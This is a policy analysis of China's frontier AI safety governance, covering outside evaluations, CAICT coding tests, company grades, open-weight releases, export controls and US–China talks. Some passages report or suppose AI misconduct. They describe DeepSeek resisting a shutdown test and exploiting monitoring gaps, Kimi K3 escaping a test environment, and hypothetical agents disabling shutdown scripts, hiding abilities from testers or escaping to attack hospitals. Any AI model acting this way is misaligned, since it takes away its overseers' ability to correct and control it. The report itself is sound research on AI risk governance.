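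Attackers who adapted their prompts to the model's defences reduced its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. But people who download the weights can run the model without guardrails, so the 40% figure applies to them.

Concordia warns that the model often seemed to recognize the shutdown test as a test, so the rates in real use could be higher or lower. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported similar results in October from a Chinese AI safety group. The group also found that DeepSeek's latest model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

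This is the closest a Chinese company has come to the outside testing that Amodei wants, and Concordia got better terms than many auditors do. But it had only an ordinary API customer's access, while Amodei wants evaluators to have an employee's access. The results also came out more than three months after DeepSeek finished this version, if "0813" is a date, as it appears to be. That was too late to inform a decision about whether to release it, though the results could still inform users.

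### CAICT's priorities and coding tests

CAICT is closer to the government than either Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia, and its work puts less weight on frontier risks. Its November 2025 report ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. A data leak from a company's chatbot gets medium priority because it is likely, although the harm is fairly small. CAICT rates loss of control as extremely severe but low on the other two measures, so it gets medium-to-low priority.

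This is a reasonable way to plan a year's inspections, but it works badly for a catastrophe that might need years of preparation. CAICT partly allows for this by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. According to AI Safety in China, the report does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which is surprising because CAICT's president has publicly stressed those dangers.

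CAICT, which designs many of the Chinese tests, also observes that foreign tests tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

Its strongest work on dangerous capabilities concerns code. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". The more detailed results suggest that the safeguards were weak:

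- Non-experts who described what they wanted in words got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks.
- Asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

If an amateur made 100 requests, about 33 would produce working attack code. But CAICT's risk levels, unlike the zones in the Shanghai framework, don't specify what a developer must do after a bad test result.

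CAICT publishes its results unevenly. When its benchmark began in April 2024, it covered a broad range of subjects, including whether models showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity". According to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the update for early 2025 reported only on how often models hallucinate, or invent facts. All 15 models did so more than 10% of the time. The coding results name the three companies, though CAICT usually keeps companies anonymous.

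ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that, for the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July. It would then issue certificates and publicize results. A company that expects a poor result can presumably stay away. The certificates reward good performance, but customers can't tell whether a model without one failed or never took part.

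### Published policies compared

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, graded nine developers in July 2026. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, assigned the grades, which run from A+ to F.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Published a full framework |
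|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | D- | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

None of the three Chinese companies has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a comparison from the previous November, also lists no policies for them, though it names policies for five American developers. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own efforts. They described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the existential risk from highly advanced AI.

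Z.ai answered the institute's survey and has some arrangements for handling incidents and managing the risks of using models internally. Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks and disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. France's Mistral came last and xAI ranked below both Z.ai and Alibaba, so the gap is not simply between China and the West.

Published frameworks also guarantee less than they seem to. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model nears a red line. Several frameworks lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. On paper, the Shanghai framework's red zone is now stricter than some of the policies that inspired such frameworks, but no company is known to have committed to following it.

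Published test results are as scarce as published policies. The research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 models had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

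The total probably includes many small or minor models that hardly need their own safety report, so the share for flagship models may be higher. Companies may also have run private tests beyond the assessments they submit for filing.

### What companies did in 2026

Several Chinese developers changed their behavior soon after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and most of the changes concerned hacking.

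In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compares with leading American models. The model had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. By late August the weights were available on Hugging Face, where one user complained in *More refusals than 5.2* that it refused more requests than GLM-5.2.

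A staged release like this gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. A couple of weeks is little time for this, since many organizations take months to install updates. Z.ai also acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

The extra refusals were a response to a real weakness in the previous version, GLM-5.2. The American institute CAISI evaluated that model, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that the safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

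In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). For an open model, this should work better than refusals, because users can strip out refusals and recover the skill underneath. Restoring a skill the model lacks requires more training, which attackers with enough data and computing power could still do.

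Moonshot acted although its models were not the most dangerous available. The British and American institutes had tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July, including on a benchmark in which the model must write a complete working exploit for a given vulnerability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A similar outside test of K3.1 Pro would show how much ability Moonshot removed.

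In August, ByteDance reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Douyin and its main AI units, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October, its research unit, Seed, set up a separate team for "alignment and preparedness". Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a Chinese report that no other frontier laboratory in China had such a department.

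ByteDance's AI safety team is meant to keep models within human intentions and safety constraints as they become more autonomous. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that the team began by recruiting ten researchers. That is a small number for a company of ByteDance's size, but ten people could write a frontier safety policy and run the tests for it. OpenAI also uses the word "preparedness" for this kind of work, so Seed probably had the American example in mind.

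### Required, encouraged or tolerated

No known Chinese rule required any of these steps.

| Step | Role of the state |
|---|---|
| Alliance commitments | Encouraged, through an alliance close to an MIIT institute |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests | State-backed research; voluntary for companies |
| CAICT's coding tests | Encouraged with certificates; companies choose whether to register |
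| DeepSeek's outside evaluation | Allowed; DeepSeek commissioned it |
| Delayed weights for GLM-5.3, weaker hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tolerated, with no public sign of an order |
| ByteDance's safety team | In line with official language, but the company's decision |

Zhang Linghan, the law professor who commented on the labeling rules, said in an interview reported by ChinAI that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming. Zhang said it relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report to the government in time.

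Officials may have spoken privately to Z.ai or Moonshot, as Chinese regulators often do with large companies, and outsiders would not necessarily know. Other motives are easier to see, since both companies want foreign customers, and a major cyberattack traced to one of their models could bring sanctions abroad and a crackdown at home.

The government has also left open how far it wants companies to go. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi's July speech first called for openness and then for AI to be secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. A developer that delays releasing its weights for a few weeks can claim to serve both aims, so a staged release is fairly safe politically. Withholding them permanently would be harder to reconcile with Xi's support for open source.

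Decisions by Z.ai or Moonshot are therefore weak evidence about Chinese policy, just as OpenAI's framework doesn't show what the US government wants. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is harder to interpret because the lab has ties to the state and to TC260's working group. The framework shows that people inside the state system have thought carefully about thresholds and are free to publish tests for deception and self-replication.

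But the laboratory can't order DeepSeek to suspend a model in the red zone, and the CAC doesn't ask applicants which zone their models are in. If Zhou's working group put the yellow and red lines into a standard and the CAC's reviewers began to ask for the results, the framework would become state policy much as the filing tests did.

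## Measures in the plans that China has not adopted

No Chinese rule requires a developer to stop training a model because tests show that it is dangerous. Other measures common in Western plans also lack a binding Chinese equivalent, although most have a partial or voluntary one. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Request | Nearest Chinese measure | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
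| Reports to government on large training runs | TC260's 2024 proposal to register systems above a compute threshold | Voluntary | A figure for the threshold and a duty to report |
| Licence to train frontier models | Ethics review of AI projects | Binding | A decision by the state; usually the company's own committee decides |
| Independent dangerous-capability tests before release | Filing tests; voluntary outside evaluations | Filing is binding for public services | Filing doesn't test for these capabilities |
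| Outside monitors inside companies | Officials' power to inspect public AI services | Binding | A permanent presence and access to unreleased models |
| Protection for whistleblowers on AI risk | General protection for people who report threats to network security | Binding | Cover for warnings about lawful but dangerous work |
| Limits on AI that improves itself | Warning in version 3.0 of the framework | Voluntary | Any limit |
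| Pause in development | Red zone in Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Voluntary | A duty to stop and someone to enforce it |

### Controls on training

If a Chinese company planned a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that only its own researchers would use, ControlAI would require a licence before the run began. Scher and colleagues would forbid the run because it is 20 times their limit. In China, the company's ethics committee would review the project and outside experts might review it again, but no known rule would make the company report the size of the run to the government. If the company later turned the model into a public chatbot, the CAC would learn about the computing resources from the filing application.

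The Chinese government presumably knows where the largest data centres are, since the NDRC reviews big investment projects. But the same data centre can be used to train a very large model or to answer millions of customers' questions, so the government can't tell from its location how it is being used.

Ethics review happens at the right time to work like a training licence, but the government would need to take the final decision away from the company and require approval for every project above a set level of compute or capability.

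### Testers, monitors and whistleblowers

The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models. But an audit done after a model's publication cannot affect the decision to release it.

China has not given outside monitors the same access as an AI company's employees. A monitor with that access would see much more than Chinese inspectors do now, and might notice that a company's internal agents had begun to disable their shutdown scripts months before the company sold any product based on them. Inspectors can demand explanations of training data and algorithms, but that power comes from rules on services offered to the public. Many large Chinese companies also have Communist Party committees, which could pass information to higher party officials, but testing models is not their members' job.

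Whistleblower protection has received little attention in discussions of Chinese AI policy. China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires officials to keep the person's identity confidential. In 2019 the State Council also called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. An engineer who saw a company fake its filing tests could use these provisions, but one who saw an unreleased model hide its abilities during testing would have a weaker case, because the company might not have broken any rule.

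Chinese officials have also discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, which cites Reuters. Without an exception for safety warnings, an engineer who showed internal test results to an outside scientist might face prosecution.

### Self-improvement and a pause

TC260 has warned about recursive self-improvement, but China has not limited it. Part of the reason may be that fewer people in China expect it soon. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, described the Chinese AI community as more interested in practical applications than in self-improvement or an "intelligence explosion". If he is right, a limit would have few advocates among the engineers who advise the government.

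A pause in AI development has even less visible support in China. Xi says AI should always remain under human control, but that does not rule out building it as fast as possible. When Anthropic called for slower development, Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. Many Chinese readers would find that accusation plausible, since Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants to keep advanced chips from China.

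The Chinese government could almost certainly stop a particular company. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was to begin. But the government has not committed to stopping an AI project in response to any specific test result or incident, so other countries cannot rely on it to do so.

### Why China favors open weights

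Chinese policy conflicts with the plans most clearly on open-weight models. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. The next day, Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

The policy benefits China in several ways. Webster points out that free models win goodwill abroad and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff. Chinese companies have too few advanced chips to serve all their users while training new models, but an open release lets customers run the model on their own hardware. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that the policy widens the market for Chinese chips and spreads Chinese technical standards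 in developing countries.

There is also a security argument for openness. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had turned to a Chinese model during the OpenAI agents' intrusion because closed American models refused to help. He considers the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

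Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* defends open release on narrower grounds. It argues that publishing Kimi K3's weights made sense, especially for a country trying to catch up, because the model was behind the frontier and probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities. The British and American tests of its hacking ability support this. But in August the model got around the British institute's test environment, so a model well behind the best ones can still evade controls.

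Transformer's argument also depends on Chinese models staying behind American ones. Once Chinese models gain the capabilities that led American companies to restrict theirs, publishing the weights would make those capabilities available to everyone. Z.ai's delayed release and Moonshot's removal of hacking skills suggest that some developers already recognize this risk.

### What the October 2026 export controls restrict

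On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed a revised list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft also covers chip design and large computing clusters.

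The proposed export controls would prohibit exports of 14 of the added technologies and restrict exports of 26 across all sectors, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The prohibited AI technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

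For most companies, the important question is how a model reaches foreign users. Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants customers in Brazil for a strong model that contains a technology on the restricted list. The table applies the commerce ministry's explanation to this case, as reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

| Route to Brazil | Likely treatment under the draft |
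|---|---|
| Brazilians use the model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| The company installs the model on a Brazilian bank's servers | Export licence |
| The company runs the model in its own computing centre in Brazil | Simplified licence |
| The company publishes the weights for the first time | Simplified licence |
| A Brazilian developer downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

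The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, and only technology already in the public domain is exempt. A first open release probably needs the simplified licence, because the weights are not yet public when the company posts them.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list is known to have been published by early December. But exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. If they applied under the new requirement, approval took less than a week, which would leave little time for serious safety testing. Concordia AI also concluded that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models.

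The ministry gave preventing misuse as one reason for the controls, and mentioned AI that can write and modify malware by itself. But AsiaOne also reports that in July officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell at the time whether such ideas came from worry about AI risks or about Chinese know-how leaking abroad.

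The details of the draft fit the second motive better. A company that offers a model through an API can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, so exempting APIs is reasonable under either motive. But a company that publishes weights permanently gives up that control, and the draft would make publishing weights easier than installing the model for a single bank. The draft would also do nothing about misuse inside China.

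If the final list keeps the draft's category of top-ranked foundation models, Chinese law will treat the strongest models differently because of their performance, which the filing rules don't do. The category would apply only to exports, so a company could still train such a model and use it in China without asking permission.

### Open weights and plans to secure them

Securing model weights usually means preventing theft, for example by encrypting the files and limiting who can copy them. The Center for AI Safety's plan treats this as a form of nonproliferation, intended to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists. Export controls and penalties for leaks could help China protect the weights of unpublished models, but not weights that developers release publicly.

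*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers release models in tiers and publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce a similar "tiered governance" of open models. Developers might still be free to publish small models, while stronger ones would need tests, a delay or restricted access. This would meet much of the plans' goals for weight security, provided that someone other than the developer chose each model's tier.

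### The China–US dialogue and the incident channel

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). The Chinese announcement didn't specify the scope of the talks. Bessent said the talks aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors" (Concordia AI, *China-US launch AI dialogue*). China's open-weight policy makes that difficult because anyone, including terrorists and criminals, can download a published model.

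China's commerce ministry described the September meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng in New York as the first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reports. The United States proposed there that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Accounts of the summit that followed in Washington differ on whether the leaders accepted this:

- China's record of the talks on 24 September, as quoted by Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, says the two sides "can continue their dialogue" and jointly prevent misuse. The quoted passages don't mention a channel.
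- A day later, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line.
- A White House fact sheet then announced both a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.
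- CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the agreement on a channel to both governments.

The accounts differ mostly because the first two predate the announcement of the channel. The two governments very probably agreed to create one, but it is less certain whether it works yet. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a November speech in which Bessent still spoke of an agreement "to establish" it.

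The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Kimi K3, for example, got around its British test environment but caused no known damage in the United States. Chinese officials might see no reason to report such an event, even though U.S. officials might consider it the kind of warning they wanted.

Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Both agreements cover military uses of AI and do not limit how capable a model may become.

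The transition plans that call for an international agreement go well beyond a communication channel between governments. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory escaped and started shutting down American hospitals' computers, a quick call from Beijing could help the hospitals respond and persuade Washington that it was not under attack. But the laboratory could still start training a stronger model the next morning. Under a verified limit, the two governments would agree on the largest permitted training run, and each could check the other's compliance, for instance by tracking chips and inspecting data centres.

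The US–China dialogue contains no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and a global alert system would come last. The United States and China have started with alerts, probably because an alert system doesn't require either side to give up anything or admit inspectors.

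The United States is also an obstacle to a verified limit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which he claimed was also China's position.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects that Beijing will not negotiate on safety in good faith and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. This approach might eventually make a limit more attractive to Beijing, but it would also reinforce the suspicion that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

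### What a national law could add

Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. These omissions may mean little if that work leads to a national AI law.

The objection is strongest for measures that ministries lack the authority to adopt. Ministries can't create a new licence by rule, so the lack of a training licence is weak evidence of what the CAC or MIIT wants. A law could create one, require companies to report large training runs, and extend compulsory tests to models that are never released to the public. It could also give outside evaluators a right of access and protect employees who warn about dangers that no existing rule covers.

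Other omissions look more like choices. TC260 could have included tests for biological weapons or loss of control in the 2025 filing standard without a new law, at least for public chatbots, but did not. The commerce ministry had the power to propose strict controls on publishing the weights of the strongest models, but proposed simpler licensing instead. A new law would not necessarily change these preferences, especially since the NDRC has promised to lower companies' compliance costs.

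A law could let Chinese regulators pause a training run in China or restrict research on AI that improves itself, but it could not stop American companies from continuing such work in the United States or give Chinese inspectors access to American data centres. Beijing is unlikely to impose a long pause on its own companies without some assurance about their American competitors, so whether China adopts one probably depends more on an international agreement than on the new law.

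China has not published an official draft of the law, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress normally considers a bill three times before voting. Even the gaps that a law could fill will therefore probably remain for much of 2027.

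## Whether the similarities amount to convergence

Several authors argue that China and its rivals are moving towards the same policies on the worst AI risks. Skeptics reply that the similarity is mostly in the language. The two sides often rely on different evidence, with those who see convergence citing speeches and voluntary frameworks and skeptics citing the rules that companies must obey.

Convergence also means that countries' rules become more similar over time. Two countries that have always had similar rules have not converged, and neither have two whose leaders now make similar speeches while their laws become less alike.

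### The published claims and their evidence

MIRI claims only that China has signaled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Of the twelve entries in its memo, seven record speeches by leaders and diplomats or government declarations and agreements, four concern individual experts, and one describes CnAISDA. None is a binding rule. In one entry, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang tells the 2025 World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Three of the four expert entries feature Zeng Yi, a scientist who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, so the expert entries mostly show one person's views.

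*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the bolder claim that the major powers are beginning to agree on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It also argues that they are settling on the same responses. The Chinese evidence for this is weaker than the article suggests.

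| Claimed agreement | Chinese evidence in the article | Actual force |
|---|---|---|
| Four extreme risks | A published frontier risk framework | Voluntary; from a state-backed laboratory and a consultancy |
| A compute threshold near 10^26 FLOP | A special tier in TC260's framework | Doubtful: the framework grades by use, intelligence and scale, and its 2024 registration proposal had no figure |
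| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and TC260's standards | The first is voluntary; the filing standard doesn't test for these dangers |
| Rapid incident reports | "China's frameworks" | TC260's emergency guide is voluntary and doesn't cover loss of control |

The compute threshold would also miss important Chinese models. GCSP's article proposes a band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, combined with evidence of unusual ability. DeepSeek-R1's training run used one twenty-fifth of the band's minimum. If Chinese developers continue to get strong results from less compute, a threshold that both governments accept could cover American models years before it covers Chinese ones.

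ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. According to the article, the report finds "complementary approaches" in countries including the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, but complementary approaches can differ from one another. The report's launch notice, GCSP's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), mentions consultations with experts in several regions as a basis for the findings. Experts who attend such consultations are probably more worried about extreme risks than the officials who write the rules are.

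An AI Frontiers article by the team behind the Carnegie study of CnAISDA makes a narrower claim with better support. It describes safety practices spreading through local institutions without any global agreement. It cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thought the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 tests were moving closer to British and American ones in both the risks studied and the methods used. This is real convergence, but among researchers. The article also cautions that China's safety research is still far less mature than America's.

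Chinese writers often emphasize the differences. In a September 2026 essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, Zhou Li writes that Washington treats AI as a tool of national security, the EU regulates first, and China pursues development and governance together while releasing its models openly. Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's forum that the CAC's July initiative on agents has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Beijing wants countries to coordinate their rules and standards, but it doesn't accept that they should all regulate the same way.

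### Regulators under Party control

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes independent regulators that would have to act even when the government did not want them to. Chinese regulators, including the CAC, lack that independence.

Local politics makes the problem worse. When the central government tried to clean up northern China's air between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Local officials could similarly protect an AI laboratory that brings their city investment and prestige. Many cities already reward companies for completing a filing.

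One reply is that a treaty doesn't need independent regulators if outsiders can check their work. China's civil nuclear regulators operate inside Party-led ministries, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections in the country. Local cheating on air pollution also became harder once Beijing sent its own inspection teams, bypassing the provinces. Central control can therefore help enforcement if the central government wants the rule to work.

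This is a good answer for a future treaty, but it doesn't make the present rules easier to check from abroad. *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026), a blog post that is mostly a ChatGPT answer, distinguishes reporting to regulators from reporting to the public. Companies give China's algorithm registry much more information than its public version contains. A laboratory could report a dangerous model honestly to Beijing without anyone abroad learning of it.

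### Information control and other kinds of control

A second doubt is that China's binding rules mainly serve to control information, and the filing tests are the best evidence for it. Those who see convergence can reply that newer measures have moved beyond content. The May 2026 guidelines on agents, which deal with interrupting an agent and reversing its mistakes, have little to do with censorship. The same is true of ethics review, which can cover projects that produce no public content.

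But companies can satisfy these newer measures more easily than the filing tests, which can keep a chatbot off the market.

The word "control" also causes confusion. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina's forum that "controllable" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy, and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In his July speech, Xi also used a more specific term, *shikong*, or "loss of control", in his first known use of it specifically about AI. Arcesati thinks the term refers to AI systems that go wrong, but doubts that Xi's use of it shows China's leaders worrying about alignment in the sense that Western safety researchers do.

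### Safety as diplomacy

A third reason to doubt convergence is that Chinese leaders may talk about safety mainly to win influence abroad. The setting of Xi's July speech supports this. He spoke to an international audience the day after 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO. The signatories included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, according to DW.

The full text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) lists openness and innovation first among four points and safety second. The passage on human control ends by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. A government that wants to weaken those controls has an obvious reason to present itself as the responsible power.

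Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives a related explanation in the same forum. When Chinese models were well behind, officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, China's leaders gain more from showing foreign customers and governments that they share international worries. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

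However, diplomacy explains the choice of occasion better than it explains the concern itself, because similar language appears in domestic settings. Xi had already warned about loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, in a discussion of future technologies in general. The July speech also refers to "inherent and secondary" risks, which closely match two of the risk classes that TC260 had used since September 2025. Xi's speechwriters were probably drawing on work already under way in the bureaucracy.

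### The weight of official statements

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but it was a poor guide to what either government would do. The signatories agreed that AI should be safe and that many of its risks call for international cooperation. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes one aim of the summits as building knowledge and consensus about frontier risks, which is a reasonable first step but requires no regulation. Since then, China has issued a filing standard without tests for the most extreme risks, and the United States has dropped a reporting rule that it had introduced two days before the summit.

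Xi's remarks in 2026 are better evidence because Xi repeated them in different settings over four months:

- In Shanghai on 17 July, Xi asked for measures to keep AI under human control.
- At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries could and should ensure that AI's development is "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).
- In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the Chinese account, this request comes after trade, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud.

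This position leaves officials a lot of choice, even though it looks settled. A ministry could carry out the July instructions with a reporting hotline and emergency drills, or with compulsory tests of unreleased models.

In a 16 November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, Qing Yuan is more explicit about the danger, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing adds, AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The journal publishes in Chinese for Party officials, so the passage is hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners. Eleven days later, the editors of *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in a shorter version of the essay that left out most of its proposals.

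Those proposals are much less dramatic than the warning. Qing wants firm safety limits but also room for industry to experiment, and opposes imposing a single regulatory model on every country. Qing lists joint risk assessment among the areas where distrust between rival powers makes cooperation difficult, and so recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. According to GCSP's article, by contrast, rivals will find it easiest to cooperate on the most catastrophic risks.

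Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay show the same agreement on the danger and disagreement on the remedy. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the Global Times editorial attacked the essay as a Cold War tactic, but also argued against American policy by warning that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

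Four days later, Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) raised commercial objections. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that stricter tests and outside audits would burden newcomers more than established companies. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, accused the leading American companies of trying to turn a temporary advantage into permanent rules. The article also noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and buying huge amounts of computing power while calling for a slowdown.

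These objections would matter in any negotiation, because Amodei wants tests and audits. American critics raise some of the same objections. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who believe that Americans who want to slow AI development and Americans who refuse both aim to contain China. This view is harder to answer, because it implies that no American safety proposal could count as sincere.

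Global Times is a combative tabloid, and its editorials are not government policy. The foreign ministry was more restrained. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but did not reject discussion of AI risks.

### Where each measure came from

China's measures may resemble other countries' because it extended its own earlier rules, borrowed from Western safety research, reacted to the same incidents, or sought diplomatic advantage. The dates rule out some of these explanations.

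| Measure | Timing | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Algorithm registry by 2022; generative AI from August 2023 | Earlier domestic rules |
| Labels | First duties signed in November 2022; detailed rules in 2025 | Earlier domestic rules and a shared problem with fakes |
| Industry alliance's commitments | December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit | Borrowing |
| CnAISDA | February 2025, 15 months after the British and American institutes | Borrowing, with a diplomatic purpose |
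| Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines | July 2025, after similar Western company policies | Borrowing |
| Guidelines on agents | May 2026, three months after the first official warning about OpenClaw | Reaction to incidents |
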